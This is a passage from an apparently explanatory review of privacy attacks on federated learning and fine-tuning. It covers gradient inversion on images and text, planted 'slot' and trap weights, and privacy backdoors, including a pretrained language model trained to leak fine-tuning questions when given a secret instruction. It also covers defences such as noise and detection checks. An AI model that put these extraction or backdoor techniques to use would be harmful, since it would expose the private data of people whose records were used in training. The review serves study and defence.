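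The second version did leak when the client normalized with fixed values instead of values calculated from the current batch. Clients normally calculate these values from the batch when training such networks, which makes the gradient depend on the images in a more complicated way and seems to hinder the search. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under their normal training procedures, even with one image at a time.

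To find out why attacks fail, the researchers adapted the five models to small images and started the search from partly corrupted copies of the real image. On the two Swin models, the search recovered the image from any starting point. On the other three, the result was only as good as the starting image. With ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a step towards the real image almost always reduced the distance more than any of ten random steps, but the attack still failed. The researchers suggest that many images match the gradient about equally well. Very small values of λ would cause this even if only one image matched perfectly.

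These results suggest that the successful attacks of 2019 and 2020 are a poor guide to the risk from a modern image classifier. They don't prove that modern classifiers are safe, however. The researchers used only one target image for each setting and chose the main one because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may make the other models look safer than they are. They also warn that medical projects often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, similar to the setups that leaked.

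### Better priors and other kinds of data

The feasibility study excluded attackers with a learned image prior, who can do considerably better. It cites GradViT, a 2022 attack that reconstructed 224 by 224 pixel images from the gradients of vision transformers, the same family as ViT-B/16. The attack used statistics from a separate, pretrained convolutional network to guide the search towards realistic images. GradViT found vision transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, although the failure on ViT-B/16 would suggest the opposite.

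A generative model can serve as an even stronger prior. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this idea to vision transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA. The attacker adjusts the input numbers of an image generator, which are far fewer than the image's 150,528 pixel values. Having fewer unknowns is especially useful with LoRA because the client sends gradients for only a small fraction of the model's parameters. However, the generator can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to make. An attacker may have no suitable generator for unusual medical scans, and a realistic picture may contain details that came from the generator rather than from the victim's data.

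Results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of records. The feasibility study describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue. The pilot used tabular data, for which a network that starts with a fully connected layer is a natural choice. On another tabular dataset, of smartphone motion-sensor measurements, the repeated-subtraction attack recovered every record in batches of 64 and 48% of records in batches of 128.

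## Recovering exact text from the gradients of language models

Text is harder than images to recover by gradient matching, but easier to recover by testing possible inputs, because a language model accepts only a fixed list of tokens and an attacker can check each one against the gradient. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, used such a test to recover whole batches of text word for word as an honest-but-curious server. The test works as long as the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's width, so wider models expose larger batches. Later attacks work beyond that limit or tolerate noise, though mostly on certain model designs or short texts.

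### Why gradient matching struggled with text

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one entry per token. Gradient matching adjusts embeddings little by little, as it does pixels, because tokens themselves can't be changed gradually. When the search ends, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest one in the table.

This causes two problems. First, a slightly wrong vector may be nearest to a different word, and one wrong name or digit can make a sentence useless, whereas a slightly wrong pixel is hard to notice. Second, the search tends to find the right words in the wrong order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne et al., 2024) attributes this to the part of each vector that encodes the token, which outweighs the part that encodes its position.

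TAG, an attack from 2021, changed how gradient matching measures the distance between two gradients. LAMP, from 2022, alternated gradient matching with random reordering of the words, and used a second language model to favour fluent sentences. Petrov and colleagues tested both attacks on GPT-2, using one Rotten Tomatoes film review at a time. TAG's average ROUGE-1 score was 7 out of 100, and LAMP's was 31. With eight reviews in the batch, both scored below 7. In one example, LAMP reconstructed "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

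Feng and colleagues' own attack, GRAB, replaces random reordering with a systematic search that tries the recovered words in each position. It also estimates which neurons the client switched off during training by dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting that switches neurons off at random and disturbs the gradient. GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the training text from BERT, a model often used to classify text. With dropout on and the embedding table frozen, it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points.

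GRAB still searches for an approximate match, and it performs poorly when many long texts share one gradient. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) tested GRAB on long film reviews with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GRAB's ROUGE-1 fell from 46 with one review per gradient to 20 with eight.

### What a weight gradient reveals about its inputs

As in the division attack on images, each weight's gradient for a single input is the input value times δ. When a layer processes several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products over all the tokens.

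Let X be a matrix with one row for each of the b tokens in the batch and d columns, where d is the model's width. The layer computes Y = XW, and the gradient for the weight that connects input k to output j is

∂ℓ/∂W_kj = x_1k · δ_1j + x_2k · δ_2j + … + x_bk · δ_bj

In matrix form, this is

∂ℓ/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Y

Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same b token vectors, with weights that differ from column to column.

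The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Every column here is a mixture of the same b vectors, so the rank is at most b. All mixtures of the columns form the column space, which therefore has at most b dimensions. If b is smaller than d, a random d-dimensional vector has zero probability of lying in this space. Petrov and colleagues proved that the column space contains every true token vector, provided that ∂ℓ/∂Y has rank b, which they say holds in practice.

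They applied this result to the query matrix in a Transformer's attention layers. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and the query matrix helps determine how much it draws from each. In the models they attacked, the matrix has d rows and d columns.

To recover images from such a gradient, an attacker has to separate the mixtures, as in the attacks on fully connected layers. This isn't necessary for text. The server knows the embedding table, so it can calculate the vector for every possible token and check which vectors lie in the column space.

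### Testing every token

Suppose a model has width 3 and a vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1, 0) |
| ran | (0, 1, 0) |

The client trains on "cat" and "sat". If the rows of ∂ℓ/∂Y are (1, 2, −1) for "cat" and (1, −1, 3) for "sat", the gradient's columns are:

- cat + sat = (1, 1, 2)
- 2 · cat − sat = (2, −1, 1)
- 3 · sat − cat = (−1, 3, 2)

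The server receives only the three columns. In each column, the third number is the sum of the first two, so all three columns lie in the same plane. The embeddings of "cat" and "sat" also lie in this plane, but those of "dog" and "ran" do not. The server can therefore identify which words the client used without working out how the gradient mixed them.

If the client had also trained on "dog", the three embeddings would have filled the whole three-dimensional space. Every word would then have passed the test, and the server would have learned nothing from it.

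On a real model, rounding errors push even the true vectors slightly out of the column space, so the attack accepts any token whose vector is within a small distance of that space. GPT-2 adds information about position to each embedding before the first attention layer, so the server can test every token at every position. In one experiment, with a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, this test cut the candidates for the first word of a sentence from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second test, using the next layer, left only the 32 correct ones.

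### From tokens to sentences

That second test also puts the tokens in order. GPT-2 and the Llama models are decoders, in which the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore build up sentences from the beginning:

1. Start with the tokens that passed the test for the first position.
2. Extend each one with every token that passed for the next position.
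3. Run these candidate beginnings through the first block of the model to get the vectors that enter the second attention layer.
4. Keep the beginnings whose last vector lies in the column space of the second layer's query gradient.
5. Repeat until no candidate can grow any further.

If the batch contains "the cat sat" and "a dog ran", the first test finds "the" and "a" in the first position and "cat" and "dog" in the second. The server then tries "the cat", "the dog", "a cat" and "a dog", and only the two real beginnings pass.

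The attack's running time grows polynomially with the number and length of the sentences, whereas trying every possible batch would take exponential time. The server can run the attack without the labels, the sentence lengths or the subject of the text. In next-token training, the attack does not recover the last token of each sequence, because the model predicts that token but never takes it as input.

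The search works much worse on encoders such as BERT, where every token's vector depends on the whole sentence. The server can't check the beginning of a sentence separately, so it has to test complete sentences. With eight candidates for each of 20 positions, there are 8²⁰ possible sentences, or about a billion billion, and DAGER tests at most 10 million. On BERT, its ROUGE-1 for Rotten Tomatoes reviews fell from 100 with one review to 67 with four and 37 with eight.

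### Width sets the limit

Petrov and colleagues ran the attack on decoders of different sizes. The table gives ROUGE-1 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which are typically 10 to 27 words long.

| Model | Width | Total parameters | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 137 million | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 812 million | 100.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
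| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 6.7 billion | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

These results fit the derivation well. If a review averages 20 tokens, 64 reviews contain 1,280 tokens, which is far above GPT-2's width, equal to GPT-2 Large's and less than a third of Llama 2 7B's. Even 128 reviews of that average length would contain fewer tokens than Llama 2 7B's width.

The three models also differ in depth and total parameters, so the scores alone can't show that width is responsible. The derivation shows that it is, because the limit comes from the dimensions of the query matrix. The attack uses only the first two layers, so adding layers or experts elsewhere would multiply the parameters without changing the limit. The test should therefore stop working at smaller batches on DeepSeek-V4-Pro than on Llama 3 405B, which has fewer parameters but is wider. If a model's query matrix isn't square, the shorter side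 sets the limit.

Other differences between models had little effect. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs (passes through the data) before the attack barely changed the scores. The attack still reached ROUGE scores above 99 on Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is more than twice the size of GPT-2's. But larger models take longer to attack. On Llama 2 7B, each batch of 128 reviews took about five hours on a single GPU.

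The condition b < d applies to the total number of tokens in a batch. Petrov and colleagues consider it "almost always satisfied" for practical language models. That is reasonable for short messages, and they also recovered 512-token extracts from court documents perfectly on GPT-2. But companies that fine-tune on long documents will often exceed the limit, even with a very large model. For example, eight documents of 2,048 tokens contain 16,384 tokens, which equals the width of Llama 3 405B.

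### LoRA and averaged updates

LoRA lowers the limit because the trained matrices are narrow. It replaces W with W₀ + AB, where W₀ stays fixed, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, which the developer chooses. The gradient of A is

∂ℓ/∂A = Xᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂(XA)

This has the same form as before, but the matrix has only r columns, so its rank can't exceed r. The token test therefore works only if the batch has fewer than r tokens, however wide the model is.

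With r = 256, Petrov and colleagues reached a ROUGE-1 of about 95 on Llama 3.1 8B. They first had to train the adapter for three epochs, because B usually starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero too. With a rank of 16, a single long sentence would defeat the test. Using a larger model with the same rank doesn't raise the limit. This result is more favourable to LoRA than the earlier one on storage, where a small adapter had room for an entire fine-tuning dataset. Still, defeating this test doesn't prove that the gradient is safe.

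Federated averaging, in which clients take several training steps before they reply, offers limited protection. The server can subtract the weights it got back from those it sent out, which gives the sum of the client's gradients multiplied by the learning rate. If the embedding table stays fixed, a token enters the first attention layer as the same vector at every step. The sum therefore still has the form Xᵀ times another matrix, and the token test works as before. In the second layer, the vectors change as the weights change, so the sentence search becomes approximate.

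The attack still had a ROUGE-1 of 95 on GPT-2 after ten epochs of local training on 16 reviews. Doubling the epochs made no real difference. Raising the learning rate fivefold, which moves the weights further, lowered the score to 84.

### Getting past the width limit

When a batch has more tokens than the test allows, an attacker can still search for complete sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. SOMP, an attack Li and Li published in March 2026, first ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient, scoring them separately for each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). It then assembles the best tokens into candidate sentences, with some preference for fluent ones. Finally, it calculates each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the client's. It picks the candidate that best matches the gradient, subtracts that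 candidate's share, and repeats with what is left.

On GPT-J, with eight film reviews in the batch, SOMP had a ROUGE-1 of 88, compared with 69 for DAGER. The gap was larger in ROUGE-2, which depends on word order, at 74 to 39. SOMP did almost as well on GPT-2, with a ROUGE-1 of 87, although GPT-2 is less than a fifth as wide as GPT-J. This suggests that width matters less for an attack that compares whole sentences.

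There is reason to be cautious about these figures. Li and Li used IMDB reviews cut off at 512 tokens. Eight reviews of even 100 tokens each would together have more tokens than GPT-2's width, so DAGER should mostly have failed, as it did on large batches in its creators' tests. Yet Li and Li report a ROUGE-1 of 68 for their version of DAGER on GPT-2. Their texts may have been shorter than the cut-off suggests, or their version may have differed from the original.

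*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a client can carry out the attack as well as the server. Every client receives the model before and after each round. A curious client can subtract one from the other and divide by the learning rate to get the average gradient of all the clients, then remove its own contribution to get the average for the others. Recovering text from this average is harder than from the gradients the server receives, because it combines the texts of several clients.

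The attack repeats four steps:

1. List the tokens that the other clients used. In models with separate tables for input and output tokens, these are simply the non-zero rows of the input table's gradient.
2. Assemble the tokens into candidate sentences, using the output table's gradient, which carries information about the text that came before each token.
3. Accept a candidate only if several of its tokens show its gradient present in the average at the same strength.
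4. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences and start again.

The repeated subtraction resembles the attack that extracts images from a batch one at a time. In one test, four clients each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, with no false ones.

Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly when the number of tokens covered by the gradient was up to four times the model's width. From a batch of emails from the energy company Enron, the attack recovered a home address, telephone numbers and a message about a medical appointment.

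Earlier attacks, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no sentence exactly in the same tests, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. DAGER can't recover the last token of a sequence in next-token training, so it scores zero on exact recovery even when it gets every other token right. The team also ran DAGER without the adjustment that gives partial results near the width limit.

The new attack also has a width limit, but it comes from a different layer, the feed-forward layer in each Transformer block. This layer processes every token separately and is usually several times as wide as the rest of the model. In GPT-2 it has 3,072 neurons, four times the model's width. The attack uses the layer's gradient to work out one unknown vector for each distinct token in the batch, and the answer is unique only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the layer's width. This limit is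 much looser because text repeats many words. The test with 128 sentences involved up to 2,048 tokens, but only 921 distinct ones.

This calculation requires the parallel-residual design used in GPT-J and the Pythia models. In most Transformers, the feed-forward layer takes the attention layer's output, so the same word produces different values in different sentences. In a parallel-residual model, both layers take the block's input directly, so a given word always produces the same values in the first feed-forward layer.

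On other designs, the researchers had to use a weaker version of the attack. In the smallest test, with 32 short sentences, it recovered four to six of them on GPT-2 and seven on Mistral 7B. Across all tests on GPT-2, a third of the sentences it accepted were not exact copies.

The attack also did worse on long texts. On 32 emails and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it recovered everything when the texts were truncated to 48 tokens or fewer. At 96 tokens the recovery rate dropped sharply, and only two thirds of the texts it accepted were correct. It recovered nothing when the server used a different update rule, FedAdam, which in the first round keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry.

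Even with these limits, the attack weakens secure aggregation, a common defence that uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Hiding the individual updates would not stop the curious client, because it never sees more than that sum.

### Softening the token test

DAGER either accepts or rejects a token, so a small error in the gradient can make it reject every correct one. TIGER, published in June 2026, instead minimises the distance to the same column spaces. It starts from a random vector, adjusts it until the resulting vectors in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the corresponding column spaces, and then picks the nearest token. For decoders, it recovers one token at a time, making 500 attempts at each.

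This makes the attack more tolerant of rounding. When the client sent 16-bit gradients, TIGER's ROUGE-1 on the decoder Gemma 3 4B fell only from 99 to 95, while DAGER's fell to zero. But Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on Llama models at 16-bit precision. The two teams used different models and thresholds, and may have rounded different quantities, so low precision may not be a dependable defence even against DAGER.

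TIGER also works better on encoders. It adjusts all the tokens at once and adds a penalty unless the recovered vectors cover the entire column space. Without the penalty, it often returned the same sentence several times. On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million parameters, its ROUGE-1 was 91 for a single 16-token passage and 60 for 16 such passages, compared with 10 and 23 for LAMP.

TIGER often recovers the words of a longer text but not their order. For one 256-token passage, its ROUGE-1 was 65, but its ROUGE-L, which requires the right order, was 27. TIGER also assumes the attacker knows the length of each text, and the width limit still applies.

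### How much noise stops these attacks

A client can add random noise to its gradient before sending it, usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every entry. The table gives ROUGE-1 for attacks on decoders.

| Attack | Model | Texts in batch | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | Highest σ tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER (adapted for noise) | GPT-2 | 1 | 74 | 21 | 6 (σ = 0.0005) |
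| SOMP | GPT-2 | 1 | 78 | 27 | 10 (σ = 0.0005) |
| TIGER | Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 97 | 94 | 71 (σ = 0.001) |
| TIGER | Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 84 | 28 | 19 (σ = 0.001) |

Different test settings may help explain why TIGER looks far more robust than the others when there is only one text. The GPT-2 tests trained the model to classify whole film reviews. TIGER's tests used 16-token passages and next-token prediction, which puts more information about the text into the gradient than classification does. The same σ also hides less when the gradient is larger, and gradient sizes vary between models and tasks.

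In *TIGER*'s own comparison, DAGER scored zero at every noise level. The comparison used a version of DAGER without the adaptation in the table, which averages the distance over several layers instead of using only one. Some of TIGER's apparent advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline.

The November attack did even worse with noise, which cut its recoveries from 100 of 128 sentences to none at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Clipping (scaling down large gradients) had no effect. A little noise still may not make the data safe from other clients. Each sentence contributes less than 1% of a gradient averaged over 128 sentences, so the same noise would hide a single text less well. The attack also accepts a sentence only if its gradient matches within tight tolerances, and the researchers counted only perfect copies. A method that accepted approximate matches might have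 recovered parts of the text.

Low ROUGE scores can also mislead, because even unrelated English passages share words such as "the" and "of". On the encoder, LAMP scored about the same with and without noise, usually between 15 and 23, so much of its score may have come from common words. TIGER's score of 19 for eight texts at the highest noise level may not reflect much recovered text either.

How much noise a client can add before accuracy drops depends on the model. On GPT-2, a σ of 0.001 or more cut the trained classifier's accuracy from over 87% to under 80%. Gemma 3 4B lost little accuracy at a σ of about 0.01, ten times the highest level at which the researchers tested TIGER. More noise might therefore have stopped the attack without reducing accuracy much. None of these experiments measured a formal privacy guarantee, which also requires a limit on each example's influence.

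In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), who also created GRAB, propose a defence that changes the text instead of the gradient. The client replaces each token with an unrelated one that has a similar embedding, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal vectors close to those for the original text. An attacker may then reconstruct the altered text perfectly without learning what the client originally wrote. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and models trained on the altered text performed about as well as those trained on the original. The defence also remained effective against attackers who knew exactly how it worked, although a better way of reversing the substitutions would undermine it.

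## Weights planted to capture other people's data

Large batches protect clients from most attacks on honestly trained models because they mix many examples into one gradient. An attacker who chooses the weights before the victim trains can undo much of this mixing by making each neuron respond to very few inputs. The attacker may be a malicious federated server or the publisher of a pre-trained model, and doesn't have to run code on the victim's machine. The share of examples recovered depends mainly on the number of planted neurons per example, so planting more neurons helps the attacker.

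Planted weights matter most when the attacker controls only the model, because a company that also writes the software on people's phones could copy their data directly. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes a business that trains its model through someone else's federated learning service, so it can choose the model but can't change the software on the phones.

### Sorting a batch into slots

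Fowl and colleagues' attack adds a fully connected layer, usually at the front of the network. Every neuron in the layer measures the same property of an image, such as average brightness, and only the biases differ. Each bias sets a threshold, so a neuron is active only for images whose measured value is above that threshold.

Take the two three-pixel images from the earlier batch example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). Their average brightness is 0.53 and 0.40. Suppose the server plants one neuron with a threshold of 0.35, which both images activate, and another with a threshold of 0.45, which only the brighter image activates. With the same δs as before, 0.3 and 0.1, the client sends:

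| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.35 | (0.07, 0.08, 0.15) | 0.20 |
| Threshold 0.45 | (0.03, 0.075, 0.135) | 0.15 |
| Difference | (0.04, 0.005, 0.015) | 0.05 |

Dividing the differences gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), which is exactly the darker image. This works only if an image has the same δ at both neurons, so the attacker makes the next layer treat all the planted neurons alike.

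Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between the two thresholds. Each such interval is a slot. The server gets an exact copy of an image that is alone in its slot, and a mixture when several images share one. It spaces the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to land in any slot. This takes only a rough estimate of how brightness varies across the clients' images, and Fowl and colleagues got a close estimate from 0.1% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

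### How many slots a batch needs

If n inputs fall independently and evenly into k slots, each of the other n − 1 inputs misses a given input's slot with probability 1 − 1/k. The chance that an input is alone in its slot is therefore

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

For a batch of 64:

| Slots | Chance of being alone | Expected number recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37% | 24 |
| 128 | 61% | 39 |
| 256 | 78% | 50 |
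| 1,000 | 94% | 60 |

When k is large, the formula is close to e^(−n/k), so only the ratio of inputs to slots matters. A batch of 1,000 needs about 2,000 slots to expose 61% of its inputs.

Experiments roughly match the formula. Fowl and colleagues put 128 slots in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked a batch of 64 photographs. Between 66% and 80% of the reconstructions were identifiable, depending on the property the neurons measured. This is somewhat higher than the predicted 61%, perhaps because a mixture of two images can still be identifiable. In a test on text, 512 slots exposed 110 of 128 sentences word for word, where the formula predicts about 100.

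Their own formula predicts less success for the attack. For 64 images and 156 slots, it gives just over 50%, while the one above gives 67%. Their figure is lower because they treat every possible set of slot totals as equally likely, which gives too much weight to crowded slots.

Each slot needs one weight per pixel value, so 128 slots for 224-by-224-pixel colour photographs take about 19 million weights, more than ResNet-18 has in total. An attacker who wants only one image per batch needs two slots, one of them so narrow that it catches one image on average. In a large batch, the chance that it catches exactly one is about 37%. Fowl and colleagues used this method to recover a photograph of a minibus, with a legible number plate, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. A larger batch therefore makes any particular image less likely to leak, but it doesn't stop the attacker from recovering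 an image.

### Trap weights

A layer in which every neuron has the same weights looks suspicious. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) avoids this repetition with "trap weights". Each neuron gets its own random weights, half positive and half negative, with the negative ones slightly larger in magnitude. Most inputs then give the neuron a negative total and leave it inactive. This makes it more likely that only one input in the batch activates the neuron, in which case the attacker can recover that input by division.

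Their experiments test the effect of width more cleanly than most in this field, because they varied only the number of planted neurons and kept the batch at 100 images. The table gives the share of images recovered perfectly.

| Planted neurons | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22% | 27% | 24% |
| 500 | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 56% | 46% |
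| 3,000 | 75% | 71% | 58% |

With 1,000 neurons, ordinary random weights exposed 22% of the ImageNet photographs, and trap weights exposed roughly twice as many. Trap weights still use neurons less efficiently than slots do, since 1,000 evenly filled slots would isolate 91% of 100 images. Random weights probably spread images unevenly, so that some images activate many neurons and others activate none. Fowl and colleagues compared trap weights with slots and recovered more with slots at every scale they tested.

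### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides each client's update behind random numbers, called masks, which cancel when the server adds the updates. If one client adds 5 to its value and another subtracts 5, the server can't read either value but still gets the right total.

This protects clients against many honest-but-curious attacks because it works like a much larger batch. It also weakens trap weights. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of MNIST digits, the share of digits they recovered fell from 54% to 2%.

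A server with enough slots can still separate the examples under secure aggregation. Ten clients with 100 images each are no harder to attack than one client with 1,000. Secure aggregation then hides only which client an image came from, so Fowl and colleagues say it reduces to "secure shuffling". A face or a number plate in the image may reveal the client anyway.

A server can also find out whose data it has recovered by sending different weights to different clients. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent one victim working slots and sent every other client slots that almost no input could activate. The summed update for the planted layer then came almost entirely from the victim. The attack worked about equally well with 5 clients and with 25. Clients could counter it by checking that they all received the same model.

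### Slots for language models

Shi and colleagues designed their attack, NeuroImprint, for federated fine-tuning of language models. A planted layer that processed each token separately would capture stray words from many texts. NeuroImprint's layer instead compresses each token's embedding and joins all the compressed embeddings of a text into one long vector, so a single neuron can store the whole text.

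The other difficulty is that clients usually take many training steps with Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that base each update on a running average of past gradients. If several texts activate the same neuron, its final weights mix them in a way the server can't undo. NeuroImprint uses a non-standard activation function that gives each neuron an upper threshold as well as a lower one. Each text then activates only the neuron for its own slot, and most of those neurons receive a gradient from just one text during the whole round.

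The server planted 2,000 neurons to capture the victim's 800 texts. For these numbers, the slot formula predicts that 67% of the texts will be alone in a slot. The attack recovered between 59% and 80% of the texts in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and optimizer, and 53% in the other one.

These rates count approximate copies. With plain gradient descent, the reconstructions were nearly perfect. With AdamW, they were noticeably worse, because it keeps little more than the sign of a neuron's first gradient. In one example about a singer's travels, the names and places were mostly right but many of the small words were wrong. The reconstructions' average similarity in meaning to the originals ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Reconstructions near the bottom of that range may not reveal much about the original text.

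Model size had no consistent effect on the recovery rate across language models from BERT to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. When Shi and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the number of texts separately, the rate followed the ratio between them. However, a larger original model makes the planted layer less conspicuous. For Llama, 2,000 slots took about 200 megabytes, less than 3% of the model.

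LoRA offers only partial protection. The attack worked just as well when the rest of the model used LoRA, but the planted layer has to be a full-sized adapter because a low-rank one loses too much of the stored information. A client that accepted only LoRA adapters would block this design.

### Whether clients would notice

Planted models often look abnormal, and several of these attacks would fail if the client checked the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) examined the earlier malicious-server attacks on image classifiers and concluded that clients could detect all of them.

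Slots and trap weights both need a fully connected layer that receives the raw image. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, so the attacker must either put a large new layer in front or make the convolutional layers pass the image through unchanged. In a ResNet-18, the second option means rewriting about 98% of the weights by hand into a pattern that never occurs naturally. Tabular models often need no such change. NeuroImprint also leaves repeated rows and unusual biases, which Shi and colleagues suggest that clients look for.

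Another family of attacks suppresses the gradients of all but one example in the batch, which the server then reconstructs by gradient matching. Garov and colleagues showed that a client can detect this from its own gradients, without inspecting the weights. For each layer, the client calculates the size of each example's gradient, then divides the largest by the sum of the others. Four gradients of equal size give a ratio of 0.33, while sizes of 9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 30. If the ratio is very high in any layer, the client can skip the round. In their tests, the attack succeeded only when the ratio was unusually high. The check sometimes flags an honest model too, but this is still useful because an example that dominates the gradient is exposed whatever the server intended.

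Garov and colleagues then built an attack, SEER, that passes this check. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder instead of editing weights by hand. The decoder learns to extract one image, such as the darkest in the batch, from the averaged gradient. The gradient looks ordinary to the client because only the decoder can separate that image from the others. SEER recovered images from batches as large as 512, including under secure aggregation. It gets only about one image per batch, far fewer than slots can, so these checks still greatly reduce how much a malicious server can take.

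### Neurons that lock after one example

Capturing data is harder for the publisher of a pre-trained model than for a federated server, because the victim may fine-tune for thousands of steps and the publisher sees only the result. A planted neuron that captures an example early would normally change again whenever another example activated it.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, solved this with neurons that work only once. When an example x̂ activates such a neuron, one training step changes the neuron's weights by −ηδx̂ and its bias by −ηδ, where η is the learning rate. The neuron's output on any later input x therefore changes by

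−ηδ · (x̂ · x + 1)

Here x̂ · x is the sum of the products of matching entries, which can't be negative if all the inputs are between 0 and 1. If δ is positive and large, the output falls below zero for every input. ReLU then blocks further gradients, so the weights don't change for the rest of training. Suppose x̂ is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), ηδ is 2, and the neuron's output on a later input (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) would have been 0.1. Then x̂ · x is 0.48, so the output drops by 2 × (0.48 + 1) = 2.96 to −2.86, and the neuron stays off.

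The attacker subtracts the original weights from the final ones and divides by the change in the bias to get x̂.

The neuron locks only if δ is positive, which happens when the model misclassifies the captured example. Feng and Tramèr therefore connect the neuron to the model's output so strongly that the prediction becomes essentially random. With C classes, the prediction is then wrong with probability 1 − 1/C. On a ten-class task, about one neuron in ten fails to lock. A neuron that fails to lock keeps firing, and in a Transformer it can ruin the whole model.

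In experiments, tampered versions of BERT and the image model ViT-B/32 leaked dozens of fine-tuning examples, including recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly perfect copies of sentences. The experiments used fewer traps than there were classes to limit the damage from failures, and the reported results cover only runs in which fine-tuning succeeded.

Both models have a width of 768, and the attack reserves part of it for capturing data and carrying signals, which lowered accuracy. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger and more capable model. A wider model should also have room for more traps, but they didn't test either idea.

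With a simpler version of their design, an attacker can tell with certainty whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data just by querying the finished model. They also tested it on models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. The leak came close to the theoretical maximum, so a loose privacy guarantee offers little protection when the base model is untrustworthy. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) also tampered with pre-trained models to make membership inference more precise.

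### Recovering fine-tuning data by asking for it

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered much more text without seeing the final weights. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data that starts with a given word. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers. When the attacker gives the deployed model the same instruction, the model repeats the company's questions.

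The attack depends on a default setting in several popular fine-tuning tools, which trains the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. The model therefore partly memorizes both. The memorized questions are normally hard to extract because a chatbot writes only answers, but the secret instruction gives the attacker a way to retrieve them.

The attacker doesn't know which words the company's questions start with, but most start with common ones such as "What" and "How". Using a public list of opening words, Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word. When they knew every opening word and took about 200 samples per question, they recovered 94.9% from a 32-billion-parameter model.

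They ran the attack on two model sizes from each of two families. The table shows how closely the models' outputs matched real fine-tuning questions, starting from the first word, where 100 is a perfect copy. Dolly is a set of general instructions, and Finance adds questions about money.

| Model | Dolly, untampered | Dolly, tampered | Finance, untampered | Finance, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
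| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 8.9 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 19.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 18.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7 | 49.2 | 23.7 | 47.6 |

The larger model leaked more in every comparison, with or without tampering. Every model was fine-tuned on the same amount of data, so the larger ones also had more parameters per fine-tuning example. The effects of that ratio and of total size can't be separated in this experiment. Larger models may also be better at following the secret instruction.

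### Checking a downloaded model

General benchmarks would not expose this attack, since the tampered model scored about the same as an untampered one, or better. A company could ask its fine-tuned model to repeat training questions and check whether it does so suspiciously well. In one test, an instruction worded differently from the secret one still recovered 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model. But this check works poorly if the secret instruction is unlike anything a tester would think to type.

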